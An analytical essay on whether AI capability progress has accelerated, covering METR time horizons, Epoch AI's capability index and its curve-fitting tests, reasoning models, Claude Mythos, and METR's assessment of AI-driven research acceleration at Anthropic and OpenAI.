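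These replies could together account for most of the gap, though nobody has measured how much each contributes. They don't answer Naam's other claim as well, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. A fixed share of impossible tasks lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. Growth would slow if employees gave the agents harder tasks as they improved, and OpenAI reported in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex work. But four months of data from one company aren't enough to settle the question. Naam's practical point still holds, because an employer who used the 27-hour figure to decide how long a job to delegate would be badly disappointed.

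### A forecast that can be scored

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. At the time, Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent progress looked faster, so Cotra's median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40.

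Seven weeks later, Cotra called this much too conservative. Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours, and agents had completed some precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

The January forecast was closer than the revision to METR's November figure, which put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, near the original median. If that horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 35 hours by 31 December, still inside the original range, and would take nearly seven months to grow from 27 hours to 100.

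METR changed the tasks between the forecast and the result, which makes the forecast harder to score. If the new tasks understate horizons by as much as the first set did for GPT-5, the 27-hour result becomes 42 hours, just above Cotra's original range. Even if they understate horizons by a factor of 2.3, the result rises only to 62 hours. Cotra's revised forecast could still prove right for unreleased models, but Cotra did not specify whether those count. A forecaster who uses this measure should name the task set and say how to score the forecast if METR replaces it.

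The two forecasts differed so much largely because there are several past trends to extend. On METR's enlarged task set, the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Extending these trends from Opus 4.5 gives horizons of about 22, 44 and 122 hours at the end of 2026. To show that a new capability pushed AI above its trend, a researcher has to choose one of these trends as the counterfactual. A result of 35 hours would be well above the first projection but far below the third.

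Cotra also raised the possibility of a payoff threshold, where usefulness jumps even though the time horizon grows fairly smoothly. Few jobs are a single year-long task in the way that fixing a bug is a single one-hour task. Most large software projects consist of shorter pieces that different people can work on, so agents that reliably did 80-hour tasks might be able to run projects of any size, with some agents managing others. If so, usefulness would jump when the horizon passed some point in the tens of hours. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

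## Reasoning models: testing the benchmark record for a break in trend

METR's figures fit several different trends, so anyone who claims that a new capability changed the trend first has to show that the trend changed. The best-studied candidate is reasoning. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length, usually in writing, before it answers. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford describes thinking before answering as a new paradigm that brought much better results on expert-level questions in mathematics, science and software engineering. A forecaster who had named reasoning as the missing piece would have expected AI's abilities to jump that autumn.

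### Putting models on one scale

Testing for a jump requires a measure that distinguishes between models both before and after it, which a single benchmark rarely does. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

The ECI, Epoch AI's combined score, gets round this with a formula from item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who sat different papers:

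chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The table shows two questions, both with a difficulty of 140.

| Model's ability | Chance if *a* is 0.1 | Chance if *a* is 0.4 |
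|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 2% |
| 140 | 50% | 50% |
| 150 | 73% | 98% |

The second question separates these three models well but would be useless for comparing a model at 150 with one at 170. The first question separates them less clearly but works over a wider range.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the index. Many benchmarks don't publish results for each question, so the method applies the formula to whole benchmarks, with a model's average score on the left-hand side. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. The original data set had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time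 comes from the scores.

Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is measured on separate tasks.

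The index describes a model with a single number, which is only roughly accurate. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an overall score of 166 in September 2026. Its mathematics results matched those expected of a model at 170, and its software engineering results matched those expected of a model at 164. The weights are also somewhat arbitrary because the index works with whole benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make its questions count about twice as much.

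### Four measures and eight curves

The fullest test for a break is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another from WeirdML V2. WeirdML sets unusual machine-learning problems and gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. For the last two measures, Epoch had results for individual questions and could use the formula in its original form.

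Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, *t* is time and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Progress at a constant rate |
| Reasoning split | A separate a + bt for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A possible jump, and a possible change of rate |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break | At most one change of rate |
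| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | A rate of progress that itself grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Infinite ability on a fixed date |

Choosing the curve that best fits the existing points would favour the more complicated ones. A quadratic always fits at least as well as a straight line, because a straight line is a quadratic with *c* set to zero. Epoch therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted data that hadn't been used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its error in predicting later ones. It then added the next data point, fitted the curve again, and repeated the process to the end of the record.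 Before looking at the results, Epoch chose the average error over the following six months as its main criterion. It also repeated the comparison after dropping single observations or blocks of data, to see whether the ranking depended on a few observations.

Epoch found strong evidence on three of the measures, all but WeirdML, that progress had sped up relative to a single line fitted from 2023 onward. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Several accelerating curves also predicted well on at least one measure, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate.

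On WeirdML, a single trend line with no break did best. Epoch suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions, which would explain why reasoning models gained less there. But the WeirdML record covers only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

Testing a curve on unseen data guards against overfitting. It guards less well against hindsight, because by April 2026 it was well known that reasoning models had done well, which is presumably why the reasoning split was among the eight candidates. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have fitted a trend line for reasoning models, since none were on sale. The study is good evidence that progress sped up and that the split describes the change well, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the change.

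### When companies release more often

A busier release schedule can look like faster progress. Suppose the ability of the best model a company could offer grows by 10 points a year. The company releases one model at the start of each of the first two years, then switches to one a quarter. The third column of this table shows the best score available each day, averaged over the year.

| Year | Scores of the models released | Yearly average, last score carried forward | Yearly average, interpolated |
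|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 105 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 115 |
| 3 | 120, 122.5, 125, 127.5 | 123.75 | 125 |
| 4 | 130, 132.5, 135, 137.5 | 133.75 | 135 |

The average rises by 10 points, then by 13.75, then by 10 again. Progress seems to speed up by more than a third in year 3, although the company's engineers worked at the same pace throughout. Customers spent most of the first two years using an old model, and in year 3 they no longer had to wait as long for a new one.

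Daily interpolation removes this effect by drawing a straight line from each record to the next and reading off a value for every day. The final column then rises by 10 points every year. It also stops periods with many releases from dominating the fit. If each release counts as one data point, year 3 has four times the influence of year 2, whereas daily values give each year the same number of data points.

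The ECI has this problem. GPT-4's record stood for almost a year after March 2023, whereas four models set records in the first half of 2026. Epoch therefore prepared four versions of its data: models that set a record on release, the main numbered releases from three companies, the best score available each day, and the interpolated daily score. Its broad conclusions were the same in all four, so the release schedule is unlikely to explain the break.

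Interpolation can't correct for the time a finished model spends waiting for release. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, when it was about one point above the trend for reasoning models. If the version OpenAI demonstrated was equally good, dating it from December would put it about six points above the trend, or five months ahead. Wildeford recalls the December results as shocking and the April release as underwhelming by comparison.

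### Nine months of progress at once

Epoch AI updated its ECI trends with data from 1 September 2026. The best reasoning models had been improving by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. The size of the level jump is the gap between the two fitted lines on the day OpenAI released o1-preview, when the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6. That gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate, or roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

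By AI Impacts' standard of ten years of earlier progress, this is very small. A stricter use of that method would ignore everything released after o1-mini. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by three points a year, and o1-mini then beat it by 6.6 points. That gain equals about two years of earlier progress, but the estimate depends on the scores of a few models, and GPT-4's score alone could be anywhere from 121 to 130.

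The change in slope has had a much larger effect than the jump. By June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the older line would have been. The jump accounts for 4.7 of those points, and the faster growth since then accounts for the rest. Someone who tested a missing-piece forecast in October 2024 would have found a modest improvement instead of the very large one visible by 2026.

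The new line has also passed a small test. Extending it to September 2026 gives a score between 165 and 166 for a record-setting model, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The match is slightly less exact than it looks, because Epoch recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, and another OpenAI model's score had moved by about a point. Still, progress in the two years after o1-preview looks steady at the new rate. The score also fits a curve that bends gently upward, but not one that bends sharply.

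### A break that came too early

Analysts who look for a break without identifying the reasoning models tend to date it before o1-preview's release. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two lines that met at a single point and estimated the date of that point from the data. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to 15. The 90% interval ran from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before o1-preview came out in September. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards.

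If the date is right, something other than reasoning models started the acceleration. But these fits force the two lines to meet, so they cannot represent a sudden jump. If ability jumps in September, the fitted line has to steepen months earlier to reach the higher level in time. Epoch's two separate lines show how large this effect could be. Extended backwards, the steeper line crosses the other in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A method that allows only a bend could therefore place the change in the spring even if ability didn't jump until the autumn.

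The same puzzle appears in METR's data. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, an online post, put the break in February or March 2024 and pointed out that several models without long reasoning were already on the faster trend. When its author repeatedly removed a fifth of the data, half of the estimated dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but some were as early as the start of 2023. Epoch's analysis of METR's time horizons put the break in October 2024. But a reader suggested fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest, and this made reasoning look like a good explanation.

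Break tests like these also give false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which progress never sped up, and their method still reported an acceleration in 38% of them on average. They recommend using it to flag periods that deserve a closer look. Their result for 2024 fell just short of their threshold of a twofold speed-up. The case for a break in 2024 therefore rests more on agreement between several measures, and on Epoch's tests with unseen data, than on any one estimated date.

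Even that agreement may have a weakness. People who write new benchmarks usually aim them at what the best current models find hard. If recent benchmarks require more step-by-step reasoning than older ones did, the upper part of the ECI scale may measure reasoning in particular, and reasoning models would seem to improve faster than their general capability does.

### Separating the ingredients

Comparing models released at the same time, or built from the same base, avoids having to choose a trend. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3's base, in January 2025. Epoch estimates that R1 took about 18% more computing power in total. R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, against 133.1 for V3. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of one of its Qwen3 models, and the "thinking" version scored 5.7 points higher than the other. These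 gaps of six or seven points are close to the 4.7-point jump between the trend lines, which supports the view that reasoning caused the jump.

DeepSeek's gain was smaller on longer tasks. METR's time horizon was 18 minutes for V3 and 27 minutes for R1, a rise of 46%. The usual relationship between the two measures would have suggested a rise of about 150%. Both horizons are uncertain enough that the true rise could have been much larger, or zero.

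These pairs still can't show which part of reasoning mattered. Around the autumn of 2024, companies began to use much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a reward for success) after the initial training. They also let models use more computing power on each answer, and the models began to write out long chains of reasoning. A reasoning model has all three, and its sibling has less of each. Researchers could separate the three by giving one trained model different limits on how much it may write, or by training two models with different amounts of reinforcement learning and holding their answers to the same length.

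A reply to the post on METR's trend suggested that companies were using reinforcement learning on programming before they sold any reasoning models, and that this may be why Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so good at software engineering in June 2024. If so, reinforcement learning arrived several months before the other ingredients, which would explain some of the early models on the faster trend.

Reinforcement learning would also explain where the gains are clearest. It works best when a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or a program that has to pass tests. The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming. Epoch warns that AI may not have improved as much on tasks whose results are harder to check, so a forecast about office work in general would need a separate test.

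It is harder to say how fast AI would have improved without reasoning models. Epoch treats every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the two groups overlap for less than six months, and the trend line for older models is an extrapolation after that point. The extrapolation may also be too low, because if reasoning had not worked, companies would have put the money and researchers into something else, perhaps larger models of the old kind. Reasoning therefore probably added less than the 18-point gap in June 2026.

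### Greenblatt's check in August 2025

Reinforcement learning had produced one jump, and a lot more of it might produce another. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found the arguments for this reasonably compelling at the start of 2025. Companies were spending little on reinforcement learning compared with the initial training, so they could increase it quickly, and they might also get much larger training runs to work. If both went well, AI might have reached a 50% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks by August.

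Greenblatt checked for a break in trend after GPT-5's release, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Companies had greatly increased reinforcement learning, and several had trained models with far more computing power than GPT-4, but none of this had produced a very large jump. METR had estimated GPT-5's time horizon at just over two hours. The horizon would have had to double every 47 days to grow from o3's hour and a half in April to eight hours by GPT-5's release. It had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

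So progress was about 50% faster than its historical rate, but much slower than the arguments had allowed for. Greenblatt noted that the data also fitted a one-time bump with o3, followed by a return to a rate closer to the old one. Greenblatt forecast a doubling about every 170 days for the next two years, and cut the probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

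Later results are evidence against a one-time bump. From o3 in April 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the ECI record rose by more than 13 points a year, about twice the rate of non-reasoning models. On METR's enlarged task set, the time horizon doubled roughly every four months between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

The 170-day forecast is harder to score because METR has since changed its tasks. The rise from GPT-5's revised horizon to the November 2026 figure implies a doubling time of about 160 days, which would make Greenblatt nearly right, but METR estimates the recent doubling time at about 110 days.

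Opus 4.6 reached the eight-hour horizon about six months after Greenblatt's check. A forecast that gave only that figure and a deadline of March 2026 would have come true without the large jump that was supposed to produce it.

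## Claude Mythos: one jump or a faster trend

It took many months of later releases to show that reasoning models had changed the rate of progress as well as caused a small jump. People began arguing over the same question as soon as Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, when they had only one data point. The model was far above the company's earlier trend, which could have been a one-time jump or the first sign of a faster trend.

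### Three dates for one model

Anthropic's own staff used Mythos Preview before anyone else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts how much code each employee contributes, and marks internal access to the model and its release as separate events. On 7 April Anthropic gave selected partners, but not the public, access to the model. Nine days later it announced Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that ordinary customers could use. In June, Claude Fable 5 set a new record on the public ECI.

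Anthropic measured the step on its own version of the index, AECI, which includes internal as well as public benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. In its documentation for Opus 4.7, Anthropic put the trend up to Claude Opus 4.6 in February at 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above, which is within the usual error.

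The size of the step depends on which date we use for the capability's arrival. In the table, we assume for illustration that staff got access six weeks before the announcement and that the public first got a model of exactly this ability in mid-June.

| Who has the capability | Date | Months ahead of the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | Late February (assumed) | 6.5 |
| Selected partners | 7 April | 5.1 |
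| Ordinary customers | Mid-June (assumed) | 2.9 |

Customers who followed only what they could buy would have seen nothing unusual in April and a modest jump in June, while staff would have seen a jump more than twice as large almost four months earlier.

However, the staff figure is fair only if analysts also date the earlier models from internal access, since Anthropic's employees presumably tried those before release too. If the delay had always been six weeks, the whole trend line would move six weeks earlier, and Mythos Preview would still be about five months ahead. The result changes only if Anthropic used this model internally for longer before release than it did its predecessors.

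The right date also depends on what is being forecast. A model can speed up Anthropic's research from the day the company's researchers can use it, so a forecast about AI improving AI should count from the date of internal access. A forecast about office work should count from a much later date.

### One point after the break

Anthropic published two estimates of the change in slope. Each uses one straight line up to a chosen model and another from there on. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the rate rises 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, it rises 4.28-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4.

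The two figures differ so much because Mythos Preview is the last point in the series and, with the later break, the only one after it. Suppose that a model is *m* months ahead of the old trend and that the new line starts *k* months before its release. The new line then has to cover *k* + *m* months of ordinary progress in *k* months:

new rate ÷ old rate = 1 + m ÷ k

Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of trend and came two months after Opus 4.6, which gives a ratio of 3.6. The ratio falls to 2.2 if the break is placed at Opus 4.5, almost four and a half months before Mythos Preview, and to 1.4 if it is placed a full year before. An analyst can therefore make the ratio as large as desired by moving the break closer to the last model. This formula ignores the scores of the models in between, so it doesn't reproduce Anthropic's estimates exactly, but it shows the same pattern.

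A late break also makes the ratio more sensitive to measurement error. If Mythos Preview's true score were two points lower, the ratio would fall from 3.6 to 2.7 with the break at Opus 4.6, but only from 1.4 to 1.3 with a break a year before the announcement.

Opus 4.7 could have served as a second point, but it had no effect on Anthropic's slope estimates because they use only models that set a record. That rule is sensible for tracking the best model in existence, but it excludes any evidence against a jump from weaker models released later. If both models had equal weight, the ratio for a break at Opus 4.6 would drop from 3.6 to about 2.3.

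Anthropic described the change as one of slope but said it did not know whether the trend would continue with later models. After interviewing the people responsible for the gains it could identify, it attributed those gains to human research and said that the AI models available at the time had given no significant help. It did not publish the details because it considered them too sensitive. If this account is right, AI assistance did not cause the April step, though it may have contributed afterwards.

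### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, added scores for models that Anthropic had not released. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but could use Anthropic's models free of charge.

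METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to that month.

| Estimate | New rate compared with the old |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

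According to the main estimate, Anthropic made almost two years of progress in one. The 95% interval covers noise in the scores, assuming METR chose the right method. The range beneath it shows how the estimate varies with the method, and its lower end is close to no acceleration. These estimates apply to well-specified tasks, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. The benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, which makes the newest models' scores less reliable.

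The unreleased models are the main evidence against a simple jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But the internal models kept improving too fast for that reading. Including the most recent ones raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for one of its smaller Haiku models.

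Adding unreleased models can itself bias the trend. If the early part of a series contains only released models, dated by their release, while the recent part includes models still inside the company, the later models are being measured at an earlier stage. If this moves the recent end of the series two months earlier, steady progress would look like 14 months of progress in 12, or 17% faster. A bias of that size could matter for an estimate of 1.1, but it is much too small to produce 1.9.

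The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers' models is harder to dismiss. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first explanation would mean that Anthropic accelerated less than the main estimate implies.

Outsiders can't determine whether Claude Mythos was one jump or part of a faster trend, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

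METR also disclosed reasons for caution. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR added that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. None of this is evidence that 1.9 is wrong, but readers could set these concerns aside more easily if they could see the data.

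### A threshold at two

The exact ratio has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes it as two conditions. Progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI automation must also plausibly be the reason, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

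In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

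METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it might be about to meet the standard for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra read METR's findings as showing that it had already met that standard.

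The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A company that commits to acting at a factor of two therefore needs to specify which models, dates and baseline it will use, because equally reasonable choices could put it on either side of the threshold.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. It found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that this might come soon.

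If Anthropic's current rate of progress is 1.9 times the old one and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate. AI would therefore be making its progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. On METR's main estimate, that forecast was too low. But if the true acceleration is 1.4, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range.

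Cotra worked out what a doubling of overall progress would demand of AI. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.) Models improve because developers use more computing power and because better algorithms get more out of it. If each normally supplies half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

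0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

Researchers' labour is in turn only one input to better algorithms, since they need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two inputs matter equally:

algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra gets a range of four to nine times because it is uncertain how much faster algorithms must improve. The labour needed then rises, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner and each new improvement takes more work. Cotra roughly guesses that AI must now be multiplying labour by about ten, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

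Anthropic assumes that a given gain in labour speeds up overall progress much less than Cotra does. In April, its staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger. Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. A twelvefold gain in labour is enough to explain a doubling on Cotra's assumptions, but falls well short on Anthropic's. So even if the staff reports are accurate, they can't confirm METR's 80%.

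People at Anthropic also disagree about the cause. Of the eleven researchers METR quoted, one considered hiring the most important cause and another put it in the top two. A third favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

### A larger model and a modest change of slope

One alternative to METR's reading combines a jump with a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart in several ways. dprkay agreed that METR's data rule out a jump alone, but found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted quite well. dprkay also tried starting the faster rate ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, because researchers need time to learn to use a new model and its successors take time to train. In that version, the faster rate was 1.69 times the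 earlier one.

This reading differs from METR's less than it may seem. The table shows total progress since the break, in years of progress at the old rate, assuming a five-month jump.

| Reading | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, then the old rate | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Jump, then 1.63 times the old rate | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| No jump, 1.9 times the old rate | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.7 |

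The last two rows are almost the same for the first two years, and the errors in AECI are large enough to hide the difference. A jump followed by the old rate gives a very different path, and the unreleased models are evidence against that path.

The obvious cause of a jump is model size. Information leaked before the announcement described a new tier of Anthropic models larger than Opus. The size difference would explain why Opus 4.7, from the smaller family, was back on the old trend nine days after Mythos Preview. Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic had trained Mythos with around 10²⁷ calculations.

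10²⁷ calculations is roughly what the industry's long-run trend implied, so that figure may not conflict with METR's confidence that computing power did not grow faster than before. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on Anthropic's trend in training compute, while Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8, were well below it. If so, Anthropic's computing power could have grown steadily even though customers saw smaller models for a while. dprkay also wonders whether METR ruled out computing power as the cause of the steeper slope but not as the cause of a jump.

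A jump in the largest models can also look like a faster trend in the smaller ones. When dprkay left the Mythos models out, the remaining models were improving by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The smaller models can't keep gaining at that rate without soon overtaking the larger ones. dprkay's partial explanation is that Anthropic could now train its Opus models on the output of Mythos, which let them catch up. If a family of models makes up a five-month gap in five months, its rate of progress doubles during that time and then falls back. Customers who knew only the Opus models would see a faster trend, partly caused by a single jump in a model they couldn't use.

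dprkay's own conclusion is close to METR's. Progress may now be about twice as fast as before, but for much of 2026 it was more like 1.5 times as fast. dprkay adds that the whole pattern could be noise that happens to match what people already expected, and that benchmark scores may tend to form straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

### A speed-up that reached Anthropic late

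In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's assessment with a different explanation. Nostalgebraist split the ECI record by company and found that the doubling of its pace in 2024 came from OpenAI, which overtook its rivals and then set most of the records. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate roughly doubled. This change is visible in the public index without AECI or any internal models.

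Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar amount, about a year apart. The industry's best score did not speed up twice. If it had, progress would have been four times as fast as in 2023. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's break may have the same cause as OpenAI's, the start of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because the agents were not good enough at the time.

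The industry-wide record fits this argument well, since it followed one steady trend from o1-preview to GPT-6 Astra. The argument may also explain METR's lower ratio of 1.4. If other companies had already accelerated by 2024 or early 2025, including their models would make the earlier period look faster and the later change smaller.

The timing fits nostalgebraist's explanation less well. By Epoch AI's classification, Anthropic had reasoning models for at least half a year before its trend changed. The explanation therefore works only if Anthropic scaled up the training well after first using it. METR could look into this because it saw data on reinforcement learning and on the computing power used for each kind of training, but most of what it learned is not public.

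METR accepts that non-AI factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about what has kept it going. Cotra's point about ideas becoming harder to find is a possible reply to nostalgebraist. If researchers use up good ideas faster, the speedup from a one-time improvement in method should fade unless some input, most obviously AI labour, also grows faster. However, OpenAI's own faster trend after 2024 began when AI could do little research, and it lasted well over a year. A new method can evidently support a higher rate for that long, perhaps because the company keeps spending more on it.

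Better evidence would come from companies that adopted large-scale reinforcement learning early. If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration at Anthropic, those companies should not speed up a second time in 2026. If AI assistance caused it, they should speed up again once their agents become good enough.

### The same question at OpenAI

Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that the detailed figures OpenAI published on its own research in November count against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so AI should be speeding up research at both companies by a similar amount unless their strategies are entirely different. Use of coding tools and AI-generated text by researchers at OpenAI had risen by about 900% since July, and code per person had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing.

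This is a fair challenge, but the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress if computing power limits how many a company can run. AI might then help researchers choose better experiments without running more of them. The figures would also be consistent with AI producing a lot of code that makes little difference.

A more direct measure of OpenAI's progress is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. If *p* rises from 50% to 60% on every piece, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI posted on 22 November 2026, records how well OpenAI's models had predicted the company's own code, which they had not seen in training.

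METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates from these data that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because under them each tenfold increase in computing power removes a similar percentage of the remaining avoidable loss. If that percentage is 20 and the avoidable loss starts at 1, the first three increases remove 0.20, 0.16 and 0.13.

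The result is some evidence of a second acceleration at OpenAI in 2026. Reinforcement learning for reasoning can't have directly caused the result, because OpenAI measures the loss before that stage of training. But the result is for code, where models may have improved faster than on other text, and usefulness may not rise as steeply as loss falls.

The research may also have been gradual. A company may improve its pretraining methods for years while training few new base models (models that have only been through pretraining), then use all the improvements in the next one. The published record would show slow progress followed by a burst, even if the researchers had worked at a constant pace. Irregular release dates create the same problem, but here the delay is between the research and the training run rather than between training and release.

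OpenAI's backlog at the end of 2025 would have to be about two years' worth of improvements. If we count the recorded fall in loss from 2022 through 2025 as one unit a year, it totals four units. Seven units a year for the roughly ten months to November 2026 adds 5.8. If research produced those 9.8 units at a constant pace over the whole period, the true rate was about two units a year. By the end of 2025, researchers would have found ways to reduce loss by about eight units, but only four had appeared in a trained model.

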